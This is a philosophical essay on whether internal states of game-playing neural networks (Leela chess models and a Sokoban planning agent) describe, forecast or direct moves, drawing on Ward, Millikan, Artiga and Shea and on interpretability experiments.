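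A box arrow fits this view better. Suppose it points down, so its outcome is the box moving down from this square. The agent can push the box down only from above, but it may have to walk there from the left, from the right or around a wall. Bush and colleagues think that the network mainly plans routes for boxes and then adds the agent's movements where it needs them. If so, the same box arrow can lead to different walks, and the arrow helps explain why the box is pushed down no matter where the agent starts. Sometimes, though, moving the agent by one square changes the box's route as well as the walk. The arrow also has a specific effect, since changing its direction changes where the box goes.

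Whether this is enough depends on how finely one divides behaviours. The arrow is a trigger if the behaviour is just the final step down, which is the same every time, but the behaviour varies if it includes the walk. Ward recognises that this problem affects the test in general. Even a heart passes if beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute count as different behaviours. Ward sketches two replies. One is to choose how finely to divide behaviours according to the purpose of the explanation. The other is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as different. The second reply suits the DRC, where the agent channels use the box arrows and mark a different path for each walk, but Ward isn't sure that it avoids circularity.

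Levels whose walls change are a stronger test because the agent may need to push a box along a different route, not just walk differently. Bush and colleagues built five levels in which a wall appeared after the first step and blocked the route marked by the arrows. In all five, the arrows shifted over the next few steps to another route for the same box. In one level, the network replaced a push straight down with a detour right, down, left and up to the same target. The figures show the arrows over the first six steps, so they are evidence that the network formed new plans, but not that it completed the levels.

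Ward's test requires this kind of flexibility, in which the outcome stays constant while the means vary. But this doesn't show that the *arrows* pass the test for the outcome "box on target", because they changed along with the route. When an arrow points into a new wall, the network replaces it instead of finding another way to move the box in that direction. The arrows would command "box on target" only if the same arrows led to different routes. In these levels, the positions of the box and the target stay the same, as do whatever network states mark them.

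The levels with vanishing walls also help to identify the constant outcome. In the two levels where the arrows stayed with the old route, that route still led to the target, so the network could get the box there without replanning. If the constant outcome were the shortest route or the most reward, the network should have switched routes. It seems to be more reliable at getting boxes onto targets than at getting them there efficiently.

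The best candidate for an instruction to put a box on a target may therefore be the state that marks the target, from which routes grow backward. One could test this by moving the mark in the hidden state without changing the board, and seeing whether the agent takes a box to the new place by whatever route is open. But this state also reflects something on the board, so it isn't a clear case of having only satisfaction conditions.

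Some philosophers would reject these results because they hold nearly the opposite view about coupling. Philosophers in a tradition that goes back to David Lewis study signals between a sender and a receiver. They count a signal as an instruction if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and as a description if the response varies with the situation. Ward counts Butlin among those who think a representation has more directive content the more tightly it is connected to behaviour. On that approach, the next-action channels are the clearest instructions in the network, and the box arrows are less clearly instructions.

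Ward answers that these philosophers assume the signal already means something and ask only what kind of meaning it has. Without that assumption, tight coupling alone would make every heartbeat a command. This seems right, but it has an odd consequence for the next-action channels. If the box arrows are instructions, it would be natural to say that the next-action channels pass on the current part of the instruction, but by Ward's test they are only links in the causal chain. This does little to weaken the view that the plan consists of instructions, since the plan is in the path channels.

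Leela's state about the 3rd move is a weaker candidate for an instruction. If its outcome is just the knight move, only one behaviour achieves it, and the state is a trigger. If its outcome is a rook giving mate on h4, the state might qualify, because in other positions a similar state could favour a different 1st move that prepares the same mate. But it would also have to make a specific contribution, so that changing h4 to another square in the state led Leela to prepare a move to that square instead, and no experiment has shown this.

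## Millikan's view that one state can describe and direct at once

The descriptive view and the instruction view each assign these states only one kind of content. On Millikan's account, a single state can have both a truth condition and a satisfaction condition, and the two can differ. Millikan was writing about animals and people, and neither the chess nor the Sokoban researchers discuss her work, so applying her account to their networks requires some new argument.

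### Functions, uses and error

A theory of representation has to explain how a representation can be wrong, and Millikan treats error as a kind of malfunction. Her central notion is the *proper function* of a type of thing, which is roughly what things of that type have done that explains why they keep being reproduced. For example, animals still have the eyeblink reflex because it sometimes keeps foreign matter out of the eye. Keeping foreign matter out is the reflex's proper function, even though it may go off uselessly much more often than it helps.

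On Millikan's view, accuracy is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a state in a game network to have content. A state that was accurate about the third move in only a minority of positions could still be about that move, if those successes explain why the network forms such states.

States that have never occurred before can have proper functions too. The mechanism in a chameleon's skin matches the animal's colour to its surroundings, which hides it from predators. A pattern of colour may be new, but it still has the function of hiding the chameleon, because the mechanism produced it in response to that background. An account of proper functions in a chess network must also allow for new states, since the network is constantly given positions that weren't in its training data.

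Millikan then derives content from function. A description's truth condition is whatever must be the case for the mechanisms that use the description to achieve their purpose by design and not by luck. Suppose someone believes that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. They may act on the belief by going to the closet when it rains, or use it to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. Both uses succeed as designed only if the umbrella is there.

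A directive is more like a blueprint. Its function is to guide its users to produce what it shows. Desires are directives even if most go unsatisfied, just as the eyeblink has a function even if most blinks are useless.

On this account, content always comes with a use. The mind doesn't start with a neutral content, such as "umbrella in the closet", and then add an attitude of believing or wanting. So a state with two kinds of use can have two contents.

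### The hen's food call

Millikan's main example is the call a hen makes to her chicks when she finds food. Millikan assumes that evolution selected the call only because it brings the chicks to the food and so feeds them. On this assumption, the call is a directive to come here now and eat. It is also a description, that there is food here now, because coming does the chicks good only if there is food where the hen is.

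The call's descriptive and directive contents can fail separately. If the hen calls when there is no food, the call is false even if every chick runs over. If she has found grain and a chick stays where it is, the call is true but that chick hasn't followed it.

On Millikan's account, the hen's call is connected directly to action, so the chick goes wherever the hen finds food. If the call instead produced a belief and a desire, the chick would have to form the belief that there is food over there, retrieve its desire to eat, combine the two in a practical inference and act on the conclusion. She thinks it is reasonable to assume that chicks do nothing of the kind. Storing a fact with no immediate use, or a goal that one doesn't yet know how to pursue, takes more elaborate machinery. She therefore expects two-way states to have evolved before beliefs and desires.

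A "direct" connection can still involve some processing. Honeybees dance to show other bees where nectar is, and there is evidence that the dance makes a bee mark the place on an inner map. If the bee uses such marks only for flying to the nectar, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation. She counts the dance as one too, because its immediate function is to produce the mark. A signal can also describe and direct at once without always being followed. For example, a bee ignores a dance that points to a place where it has previously encountered a large body of water. Similarly, the Sokoban agent mostly ignored altered arrows that would have led to an obvious deadlock.

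### Intentions and the carbon copier

Millikan suggests that human intentions are probably two-way states as well. They are clearly directive, since they perform their function when the person does what they intend. It is also plausible that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that they will do it. Millikan explains why an intention might do both jobs:

1. A person's brain already holds a representation of what they are definitely going to do, because it uses one to guide their actions.
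2. The person also needs to take this settled future into account when deciding what else to do. Someone who is going to Paris on Friday can't agree to have dinner at home that evening.
3. A second copy for this purpose would waste space and need extra mechanisms.
4. Evolution therefore probably reused the first representation as a description.

The descriptive and directive contents differ in the hen's call but are the same in an intention. An intention to go to Paris on Friday directs the person to go then and also describes them as going. The direction of explanation differs too, since the call leads from a fact about the world to an action, while an intention leads from a goal to a representation of the future world.

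The philosopher Donald Davidson's example of a carbon copier challenges the link between intending and believing. A man presses hard as he writes because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies, but he doubts that the last sheets will be legible. If all ten are, he has made them intentionally. So he seems to have intended something he didn't believe he would achieve.

Millikan doesn't discuss this case in her paper. She claims that if intentions are two-way states, this is a biological or neurological truth about them and not part of the concept, so one exception wouldn't refute her view. But the exception limits her argument, which concerns what a person is *definitely* going to do. The man making the copies probably wouldn't promise them to ten colleagues, because he can plan on pressing hard but not on getting ten copies. His representation of the ten copies guides his hand without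 also informing him about the future, so it seems to be purely directive.

An intention would then be a two-way state if the person also used it as information, which may vary from case to case. Researchers can look directly for this use as information in a network.

### Whether training can supply functions

This view applies to a network only if the network's states have proper functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who base content on functions usually take an item's function to be what it was selected for, by natural selection or "some other similar process". Millikan thinks that words and grammatical patterns, which are not passed on by genes, also have proper functions, because speakers keep reproducing them for their effects on hearers. In *Millikan’s Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Jacob (2015)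 finds her approach impressive partly because it covers both states inside a single brain and the signs of a language.

Training a network differs from evolution in that it repeatedly adjusts one set of weights instead of breeding from a population. Applying Millikan's account to a network therefore requires two assumptions. The first is that keeping and strengthening weights because of their effects is similar enough to reproducing a trait because of its effects. The second is that training kept the weights behind these particular states because of what the states do, not as a by-product of something else. Ablation makes the second assumption more plausible but can't establish it, because it shows what a state does now, not why the network came to have it.

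The closest application of Millikan's view to a neural network is Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that stand for words. Mallory argues that they are pushmi-pullyu representations and that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding of "butter" describes how people use the word, not what butter is like, so its content stays close to the data that shaped it. Leela's training raises the same issue, because the network learned from the results of another program's search.

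### What must be true for the knight move to succeed

In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, later layers of Leela's network use the state at h4, partly through the attention head that carries information from h4 to g6, and this raises the knight move's score. To find the state's truth condition, we need to know what purpose raising that score serves.

Training taught the network to match the results of a tree search, so raising a move's score was useful when the search favoured that move. (Jenner and colleagues' later fine-tuning mostly rewarded the network for preserving what it already did.)

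A good search won't favour giving up a knight unless the player gets something in return, which here is checkmate. For the knight move to succeed as designed, rook to h4 must be checkmate after White moves the knight and the pawn takes it. With a pawn on h6, there would be no checkmate, and a network in the same internal state would give up the knight for nothing. The checkmate condition is a fact about the game tree, not a forecast of Leela's play, since the training error didn't depend on Leela's later moves.

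The state at h4 guides the later layers to favour the knight move, so it directs the network to play the knight to g6. It doesn't direct the rook move, since nothing of the state remains when that move is due. Its descriptive content is about the rook two moves later, so the descriptive and directive contents differ, as they do in the hen's call.

This result depends on what one takes the later layers to be for:

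| Function of the later layers | What must hold when the state at h4 makes them favour the knight move |
|---|---|
| Matching the search | The search favours the knight move because of the line with the rook on h4 |
| Finding the best move | After the exchange on g6, rook to h4 is checkmate |
| Winning games | Rook to h4 is checkmate, and Leela will go on to play it |

The first answer is closest to Mallory's view of word embeddings. It differs from the second only where the search makes a mistake, such as missing a mate. The second seems better, because explaining why the search favoured such sacrifices requires mentioning the mates.

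The third answer brings back the idea that the state forecasts the network's own play. It has some merit, since people choose networks partly for how strongly they play, and a sacrifice wins only if the network finds the follow-up. But people choose whole networks this way, while training shaped the particular weights that produce and use the state at h4.

Leela also uses information about the 3rd move to estimate who will win. The information has the same truth condition in this use, but it doesn't direct any move. The state can still direct the knight move, but the additional use makes Leela less like a chick, which has only one use for the hen's food call, and more like a person who can use the fact that the umbrella is in the closet in several ways.

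### Several uses for one Sokoban arrow

Sokoban arrows are more like intentions. The network uses the same path channels to choose its next action and to plan further moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues traced both connections:

- **Action:** some parts of the next-action channels subtract box movements from agent movements, after shifting them to line up. In the researchers' example, this leaves activity only at the agent's square. The agent's path channels for each direction also suppress the next-action channels for the other three.
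- **Planning:** arrows for a box also help to extend its route and to build the agent's path, which stops at the agent and at boxes.

Millikan had to infer that brains reuse representations, arguing that duplicates would be wasteful. In this network, researchers can see the reuse in the weights. Her argument would have been unreliable here because the network has many duplicates. It has up to six box channels for a single direction, and the agent channels hold a shifted copy of the box's route.

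But Millikan's argument is about planning *around* an action, which means treating the action as settled and adjusting other decisions to fit. This uses the plan as a description, and not all planning does. When the network turns "push the box down" into "stand above it and move down", it is computing how to carry out the push, and an instruction would be enough for that. Similarly, someone told to paint a ceiling can fetch a ladder without predicting that the ceiling will get painted.

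Suppose the network delays one push until a box has moved right from a certain square. The delay works as designed only if the box will move right from there. The "right" arrow then both describes and directs that move, as an intention does.

Acting on the arrow gives it another truth condition. Pushing the box right helps the agent only if the push leads towards a target, just as running to the hen helps a chick only if there is food. One arrow could therefore have three contents:

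| Use of the arrow | Kind of content | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agent's push | Directive | Push the box right from here |
| Choosing the agent's push | Descriptive | A push right from here leads towards a target |
| Planning other moves around the push | Descriptive | The box will move right from here |

Millikan finds three contents in an ordinary sentence, the same number as in the arrow. When the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence directs people to end the meeting. It also has two truth conditions, that the chair has the authority to adjourn the meeting now and that the proceedings will actually end. If everyone ignores the chair and keeps debating, the sentence meets the first condition but not the second. Likewise, an arrow that marks a good push the agent never makes would be true of the level but false as a forecast.

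### How far one box's plan constrains another's

The third content in the table requires the network to plan some moves to fit with others. This is useful in Sokoban because a box on its target can block the other boxes.

Researchers have traced one such constraint in detail. When one box will move right from a square and another will later move down from it, the active "right" arrow keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the first push is over. Taufeeque and colleagues averaged the activity over many squares where one push follows another in a different direction. In every direction except up, the long-term activity for the later push fell after the first push.

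Delaying the second push makes sense only if the first one will happen, so by Millikan's method the arrow for the first push has the truth condition of a forecast. But this is a very limited way of planning around the first push, because its arrow affects when the second push becomes active, not where the second box goes. The mechanism is also local and closely resembles the competition between two possible directions for a single box.

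The corridor levels that Bush and colleagues built give better evidence. Adding a single arrow for the agent's later step into the corridor could be enough to stop the agent from blocking the way with the near box, so information about one movement changed a decision about another. Keeping the corridor open is worthwhile only if the agent will later use it, so the arrow also seems to be true only if the agent later takes that step, as a forecast would be.

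This result comes from a different network, and nobody has traced the mechanism behind it. In the FAR.AI network, the signals that stop a path from growing come from the current image of the board or from channels for fixed features, such as targets. Taufeeque and colleagues don't describe anything that would mark a square as blocked because another box will be there later. To test for such a mechanism, researchers could build a level in which the shortest route for one box crosses the square where another will come to rest. If the first box's path avoids that square before the second box arrives, they could erase the second box's arrows and see whether the path returns to the shortest route.

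A network could also be like the carbon copier, set to make a push without relying on the push succeeding. One sign would be a complete route to a target alongside a low estimate of future reward. But Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network makes this estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. If so, the estimate is not independent evidence of whether the network relies on the route succeeding.

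### Artiga's argument that every representation is two-way

Finding two-way states in these networks may be less of a discovery than it seems. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that on a theory like Millikan's, every possible representation is two-way. *Teleosemantics* is the name for theories that derive content from functions. Most versions place a representation between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it. For example, a beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers hear the splash and hide. The argument runs as follows:

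1. A state is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer with the right functions. The producer's function is to help the consumer by making the state when a certain situation holds. The consumer's function is to produce certain effects, and the situation helps to explain how it does so.
2. Two things are true of any such state.
   - (a) Even the least detailed explanation of how the consumer has performed its function has to mention some situation. For the splash, this is danger, because hiding when there was none wasted time and energy.
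   - (b) The state has the function of making the consumer produce some effect. For the splash, this is hiding.
3. If (a) is true, the state describes that situation. This is how teleosemantics defines descriptive content.
4. If (b) is true, the state commands that effect. This is how Artiga understands Millikan's definition of directive content.
5. Therefore, every representation both describes and commands.

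The conclusion follows from definitions, so it applies to every possible representation, not only those that exist. Millikan and others who use the category don't want this result, because they think there are also pure descriptions and pure commands.

Artiga thinks the argument also removes the main reason for believing in two-way states, which is that they seem to explain the origin of pure commands, such as desires and orders. On this explanation, states that both describe and direct evolved first, and the two jobs separated later. But a theory on which pure commands are impossible can't explain their origin, so it has no advantage over a simpler theory on which basic representations only describe. Artiga leaves open whether to give up two-way states or revise teleosemantics.

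One objection is that premise 4 should apply only to states tied to a particular response. The hen's call leads to one kind of behaviour, while a belief about an umbrella can lead to many. Artiga answers by imagining beavers that respond to a splash in different ways. Some hide, some flee, some attack the predator, some return to protect the burrow, and some stop and reflect on what to do. The splash still describes danger, because all these responses were useful only when there was danger. But to work out what the splash describes, we need to know which responses count. If they form a definite set, Artiga argues, the splash has the function of producing that set, and premise 4 applies after all.

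Another option is to say that only basic representations, such as those in bacteria or frogs, are two-way. This requires an objective difference between basic and other representations that explains why their content differs in kind. Artiga doubts that there is one, since teleosemantics usually treats representations as a continuum from the simplest to the most complex. Millikan also counts some sentences as two-way, such as a parent's "We don't eat peas with our fingers", so the division could not simply be between basic and complex representations.

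### Two replies to Artiga

Millikan has replied that the argument rests on misunderstandings of her position and leaves out central features of her theory that are incompatible with its conclusion.

Her 1995 paper suggests that one way to resist the argument might be to question premise 4. If a directive is like a blueprint, it has to show what its users are to produce, not just have the function of helping them produce something. The hen's call does this, because where the chicks go depends on where the call comes from. The belief that the umbrella is in the closet helps produce many kinds of behaviour, such as fetching the umbrella, lending it or no longer asking Susan for it, but it doesn't show any of them.

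Premise 3 is open to a similar objection. Climbing a mountain requires air to breathe, but a desire to climb one doesn't describe the air. In Millikan's wording, a description *adapts* its users to its truth condition, and the desire doesn't adapt the climber to the air.

If these objections are right, there can be pure descriptions and pure commands. But Millikan's supporters would still have to say exactly how a state must correspond to an effect in order to command it.

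A separate reply doesn't depend on Millikan's theory of content. The reason to believe in two-way states is that they explain how simple organisms adapt their behaviour to varied surroundings without inference, and this holds whatever gives the states their content. If teleosemantics can't distinguish two-way states from others, that is a problem for teleosemantics.

This reply makes the absence of inference the reason for having a category of states that describe and direct at once. But people constantly reason from their intentions to other decisions, so the category would do little to explain intentions. A state that merely replaces inference might also be only a borderline case of a representation.

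### What the dispute means for the two networks

If Artiga is right, calling the state at h4 or a Sokoban arrow "pushmi-pullyu" adds nothing to calling it a representation. The channels that mark targets and Leela's estimate of who is winning would also count as pushmi-pullyu. Specifying *what* each state describes and directs would still be informative. Leela's state would describe a mate with the rook and direct a knight move, while a Sokoban arrow would describe and direct the same future push.

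The label is more informative if a directive has to work like a blueprint, where changing the blueprint changes the building to match. Sokoban's box arrows meet this requirement well, since changing an arrow's direction usually changes the direction of the push. The target channels don't specify any particular push, although they may represent where a box should end up. It is harder to show that Leela meets the requirement, because nobody has yet inserted a different third move and seen the first move change to suit it. The knight move depends on the state, but changing the state might not change the move to match.

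If two-way states must do without inference, then whether the network's arrows qualify depends on how the network forms and uses them. In the Sokoban network, the connection from arrow to action is short, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe no step at which the network combines the arrow with a separate goal. But the goal has already influenced the arrows, because the network builds them from the positions of boxes, targets and walls. Something like practical inference comes before the arrow, as deliberation comes before an intention, whereas the hen's call makes such inference unnecessary.

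In Leela, several layers separate the state at h4 from the choice of move. Those layers might simply raise the score of a sacrifice whenever a certain pattern is present, which would be close to the chick's response. Or they might compare what the sacrifice achieves with what it gives up, in which case the state at h4 would be more like a belief that the network uses to decide on a move.

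## Lines the network considers but does not choose, and the opponent's replies

A player working out a chess combination considers some moves that they will never make, either because the moves are the opponent's or because they belong to a line the player rejects. Forecasts, game-tree facts and instructions mostly coincide for moves that the network goes on to play, but they differ for these other moves, provided that the networks have states about them at all.

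### How far ahead Leela looks, and in which puzzles

Most of the evidence for chess comes from Cruz, who used the same version of Leela and the same methods (patching, probing and ablation) as Jenner and colleagues. Cruz tested the network on the earlier study's set of about 22,000 puzzles, another 2,200 whose principal variation is seven moves long, and 609 with two good first moves.

Cruz sorts the puzzles with a code that numbers the squares in the order moves first land on them. The knight-sacrifice puzzle is a 112, because the knight and the pawn that captures it both land on g6 (square 1) and the rook lands on h4 (square 2). In a 123, all three moves land on different squares.

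The probes become less accurate for more distant moves. For the 7th move their accuracy is low, though still above that of probes on a network with random weights, and patching that move's square has only a small effect. Seven moves therefore seems to be about the limit. The 5th move's square has a noticeable effect in most types of five-move puzzle, but how large it is depends on the pattern of captures:

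| Player's move, opponent's reply, player's next move | Code | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player then moves elsewhere | 112 | Strongest |
| All three moves land on different squares | 123 | Weaker |
| The player's next move lands where the opponent has just moved | 122 | Weakest |

The same order holds for moves 3, 4 and 5, and roughly for moves 5, 6 and 7. Similarly, in puzzles coded 11223, the attention head L12H12 carries information from the 5th move's square to the squares of both the 1st and 3rd moves. Leela thus seems to reuse one mechanism at different distances. In exceptions such as 12334, the head mainly carries information from the 3rd move, although the pattern predicts the 5th. Another head, L12H17, matters more in longer lines that don't end in checkmate.

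The opponent's moves, the 2nd and 4th, are harder to interpret. Patching shows no clear direct role for either, but probes predict the squares of both with high accuracy. Some of this accuracy does not depend on look-ahead, since probes on the random network also predict the 2nd move fairly well.

The 4th move is harder to read than the 5th, although it comes sooner. Cruz suggests that Leela may represent the opponent's moves less directly or with more uncertainty. The choice of puzzles could also explain the difference. The filter required the 2nd move to be obvious to a weak network but set no such condition on the 4th, so the opponent may have had a real choice there.

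### Two first moves at once

To look for lines that Leela considers but may not choose, Cruz needed puzzles with exactly two serious candidates, A and B. Leela had to give each first move a probability of at least 30%, and the 2nd and 3rd moves that followed at least 70%. Cruz also excluded checkmates, because Leela seems to treat them differently. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified, and the groups in the published results contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

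Patching the square of B's first move consistently made Leela more likely to choose A, and vice versa. Patching the square of B's third move often had the same effect. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines and their later consequences.

The result is a little less surprising than it sounds, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose Leela gives A and B 45% each and all other moves 10%. If patching lowers only B's score, by 1, B falls to 23% and A rises to 63%, even though the network's treatment of A hasn't changed. So the experiment shows that information about B's third move supports B's first move, but it doesn't show a step at which the network compares the two lines. L12H12 also seems to work on each line separately, with little information passing between them.

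Another of Cruz's tests uses ten puzzles in which the first two moves are the same but two different third moves give mate. In the example with the strongest effect, both mates support the same first move, although L12H12 contributes fairly little. Leela can play only one of these mates, so forecasts that it will play each one can't both be true, and it couldn't follow instructions to play both. But it can be true of the game tree that each move would give mate, and either fact is a good reason to play the first move.

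### Separate pathways in a newer Leela network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studies a stronger Leela network, BT4, in finer detail. Without search, BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mates in five. The researchers trained a substitute for each part of each layer. Each substitute produces nearly the same output as the original part using 16,384 *sparse features*, only 30 of which are active on any one square. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to stand for something recognisable, such as an opposing knight or the squares that an opposing rook covers along its rank.

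The researchers checked many of these labels against the board. The knight feature's label was right every time, while the label for a feature for mate threats by the opponent's queen was right 67% of the time. The substitutes are also approximate, with errors up to about 30% of the size of the original output.

To find the *pathway* behind a candidate move, the researchers remove each active feature in turn and see how much the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and link two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one. They then compare the pathways for the network's two favourite moves by taking the top 100 features for each:

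$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{number of features in both sets}}{\text{number of features in either set}}$$

| Positions | Average overlap | Roughly how many of the 100 features are shared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Favourite ahead by at least 80 percentage points | 1.63% | 3 |
| Top two within 20 points of each other | 8.39% | 15 |
| Top two moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
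| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Less than 1 |

In positions with a clear favourite, removing a feature changes later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the other pathway by only 1.8%.

Here, "parallel" means that the features behind one candidate move are mostly different from those behind another and have little effect on them. Some separation is expected because the network computes each move's score from the vectors at that move's two squares. The result fits Cruz's finding that L12H12 treats two lines separately. The lines may compete only when the network turns their scores into probabilities.

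### A mate in one at 28.8%

The most detailed example in the BT4 study is a position where White can mate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gives this move only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to its top move, a pawn capture on g7, and 26.1% to another queen move.

The mate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7 and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from capturing it. The researchers found features for both facts. When they blocked the information passing from d3 to h7 in three bishop features, the probability of mate fell to 23.4%, and a stronger intervention on the same features reduced it to 0.7%. The rook feature was active on g7 but not on h7. When they copied its activity to h7, as if the rook covered that square too, the probability fell to 9.3%.

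White's pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, apparently lowered the network's probability of mate. Taking the pawn off the board raised that probability to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. The researchers think BT4 gives too much weight to defense in this position.

The rook experiment changes how the network represents the opponent's options. After the intervention, the network's state wrongly indicates that Black's rook covers h7, and the network becomes less likely to choose a queen move that would be bad if the rook did cover that square. This is the effect one would expect from a false description. The intervention changes less than inserting a different line of play would, because the feature concerns what the rook covers now.

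BT4 also represents the opponent's options in a position with the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4. The pathway for the knight move includes features for Black's h-pawn, which covers g6, and for the rook's attack from h4.

### What a state about the opponent's reply could mean

In the original puzzle, capturing the knight is Black's only reply. To separate the readings, suppose that Black could also move the king, but would then lose faster. A state in White's network that concerns the pawn's capture could have any of these contents:

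| Content | Black captures | Black moves the king instead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast: Black will capture | True | False |
| Game-tree fact: capturing is Black's best reply | True | True |
| Instruction: capture the knight | Carried out, but not by White | Not carried out |

The easiest interpretation to reject is that the state is an instruction to move Black's pawn, because the later layers of White's network, which use the state, don't move that pawn. The state isn't an instruction even if the same network also plays Black, because none of it remains when Black's turn comes.

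The instruction reading has two better defences. First, White can sometimes *force* the capture, so the instruction might be "make Black capture". That could work where Black has only one legal reply, but not where Black has a choice. Second, a directive can be for an outcome that one has no power to bring about. Millikan counts the desire that it rain tomorrow as a directive, even though nobody can make it rain. White might similarly "want" Black to capture.

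However, she also says that mechanisms for forming desires are supposed to produce desires that would benefit the organism if fulfilled. The opponent's best reply is, by definition, the one that leaves White worst off, so a network playing White that wanted its opponent to find that reply would have a desire that such mechanisms are not supposed to produce.

This leaves the forecast and the game-tree fact. Which is the better reading depends on what the network needs to get right about the reply. In a game tree, a first move $m$ is only as good as the worst position that any reply $r$ can leave the player in:

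$$\text{value}(m) = \min_r \ \text{value}(m, r)$$

If Black has a better reply that the network has missed, the sacrifice may fail. But if Black plays something worse than the best reply, White does at least as well as expected. The sacrifice can therefore succeed as designed even if Black doesn't capture, as long as Black has no better reply than capturing. On Millikan's account, that makes "capturing is Black's best reply" a better truth condition than "Black will capture".

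*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model trained to draw a chess puzzle's solution move by move, including the opponent's replies. The training examples show the opponent's best replies, so a drawn reply counts as correct if it matches the solution, whatever a real opponent does. The researchers play only the first move, wait for the actual reply and run the model again. With the same amount of training, predicting several moves made the first move more accurate, so predicted replies can be useful even if the opponent never plays them.

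### Testing the reply with a weak opponent

A network might still predict the opponent's replies, which would be useful against weak players. Suppose White can choose between a safe move that gives a 60% chance of winning and a move that sets a trap. The trap gives White a 95% chance if the opponent misses the right reply, but only 30% if the opponent finds it.

| Opponent | Chance of finding the right reply | White's chance with the trap | Better choice using forecasts | Better choice assuming the best reply |
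|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 36.5% | Safe move | Safe move |
| Weak | 30% | 75.5% | Trap | Safe move |

The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the board, so it can't tell who it is playing. Having it play a weak opponent therefore wouldn't show whether its state for the 2nd move represents the best reply or forecasts what the opponent will play. Researchers could retrain it against an opponent that makes predictable mistakes, and check whether that state shifts from the best reply to the likely mistake. But retraining would reward the network for exploiting those mistakes and might turn a state that had represented the best reply into a forecast.

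Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves, makes it possible to avoid this problem because it takes separate ratings for the player and the opponent. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) always set the two ratings equal and studied positions where raising them changes the network's choice from a blunder to the best move. The network chose the best move 14.4% of the time in the lowest rating band and 89.4% in the highest. Yet probes for 172 facts about the board, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy hardly varied with the rating. Maia-2 apparently keeps much the same description of the position but uses it differently at different ratings.

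The test would be to keep the player's rating high and lower only the opponent's. If a probe's prediction of the opponent's reply then changes from the best reply to a typical beginner's mistake, the state behaves like a forecast, and if the prediction stays on the best reply, the state behaves like a fact about the game tree. Maia-2 may not represent replies at all. Even if it contains a forecast, that would not show that Leela contains one, because Maia-2 was trained on games between people, who sometimes set traps for weaker players.

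### Two routes for one box

Sokoban has no opponent, but the network still considers routes it does not choose. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes. The network at first extends both, and "down" suppresses "right" at the box only during the second step.

Until then, the channels' roles do not mark either route as the plan. The arrows on the losing route are false if they are forecasts of the agent's play, and if they are instructions, the agent does not follow them. But the network is working well, so it seems wrong to count these arrows as failures. Three other accounts might explain them.

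**A supposition.** Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes something similar in rats. A rat has "place cells", each of which is active when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat's brain works out a route in advance, these cells also become active for places where the rat isn't. Shea suggests that a cell's activity then means something like "suppose you were at x". The link from one cell to the next describes a real fact, that y is near x, and leads to the conclusion that y would be nearby. Suppositions are neither true nor false, and nobody has to carry them out. (Shea leaves open another possibility, that the cell merely picks out a place, as a name does, without saying anything about it.)

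In Sokoban, a right arrow would mean "suppose the box goes right from here", and the plan-extension kernels would supply the fact that a box pushed right ends up on the next square. Drafting a route that turns out to be a dead end would then not be a mistake, because choosing well includes considering bad options.

The rat's place cells have a separate mode for working out routes, while the Sokoban network works out routes and chooses actions at the same time, using the same channels. If it has to act too soon, it may act on a bad plan that it should still only be considering. This would help explain why the agent that Bush and colleagues trained solves more levels when it first has to stand still for five steps.

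The arrow might instead represent a **conditional fact**, that pushing a box right from here leads towards a target. This is true of both routes in the level, whichever one the network chooses. In chess, the equivalent is that line B's third move would be good after its first two. But on this account, a draft plan that leads to a dead end is false from the start. That judgment seems harsh while the network is still checking the route, though less so once the agent acts on the draft.

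Millikan argues that representing a possible action is directive, because such a representation serves its function only when someone acts on it. Her example is an animal that sees paths to walk on and things to grasp. There would be no reason for it to represent what it can do if this never led it to act. Such representations need to lead to action only sometimes, so the representation of a rejected route can still be directive, much as an unsatisfied desire is.

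This fits the Sokoban network fairly well. The losing arrow uses the same channel as arrows the agent does follow. Shea notes that organisms often have conflicting directives and choose between them by strength, possibly through how active each one is. The two arrows at the box would then be more like competing desires than orders.

Millikan also cites evidence that imagining a movement and making it partly use the same area of the brain, and Marc Jeannerod's suggestion that imagining is action with the normal connections to the motor pathways inhibited. This is only partly comparable to the Sokoban network, because inhibition in the network removes the losing arrow itself, while the inhibition Jeannerod describes stops the movement and leaves the image.

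Her argument is less convincing for options that the network represents in order to avoid them. A chess player who sees that a capture would lose the queen benefits from not making the capture. The opponent's options are an even clearer case, because the network can never carry them out itself. BT4's feature for mate threats by the opposing queen is useful if it helps the network prevent the mate. Millikan could treat such a state like an animal's danger signal, which describes a danger and directs a response to it. The state would then describe the opponent's threat and direct the network to stop it, but it still wouldn't direct the threatened move.

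These cases need more than one account. Leela's states about rejected lines and the opponent's replies are best understood as conditional facts, because Leela uses them to make a first move more or less attractive. The Sokoban arrows seem to be instructions as well as descriptions, because the network can act on them before it has finished choosing.

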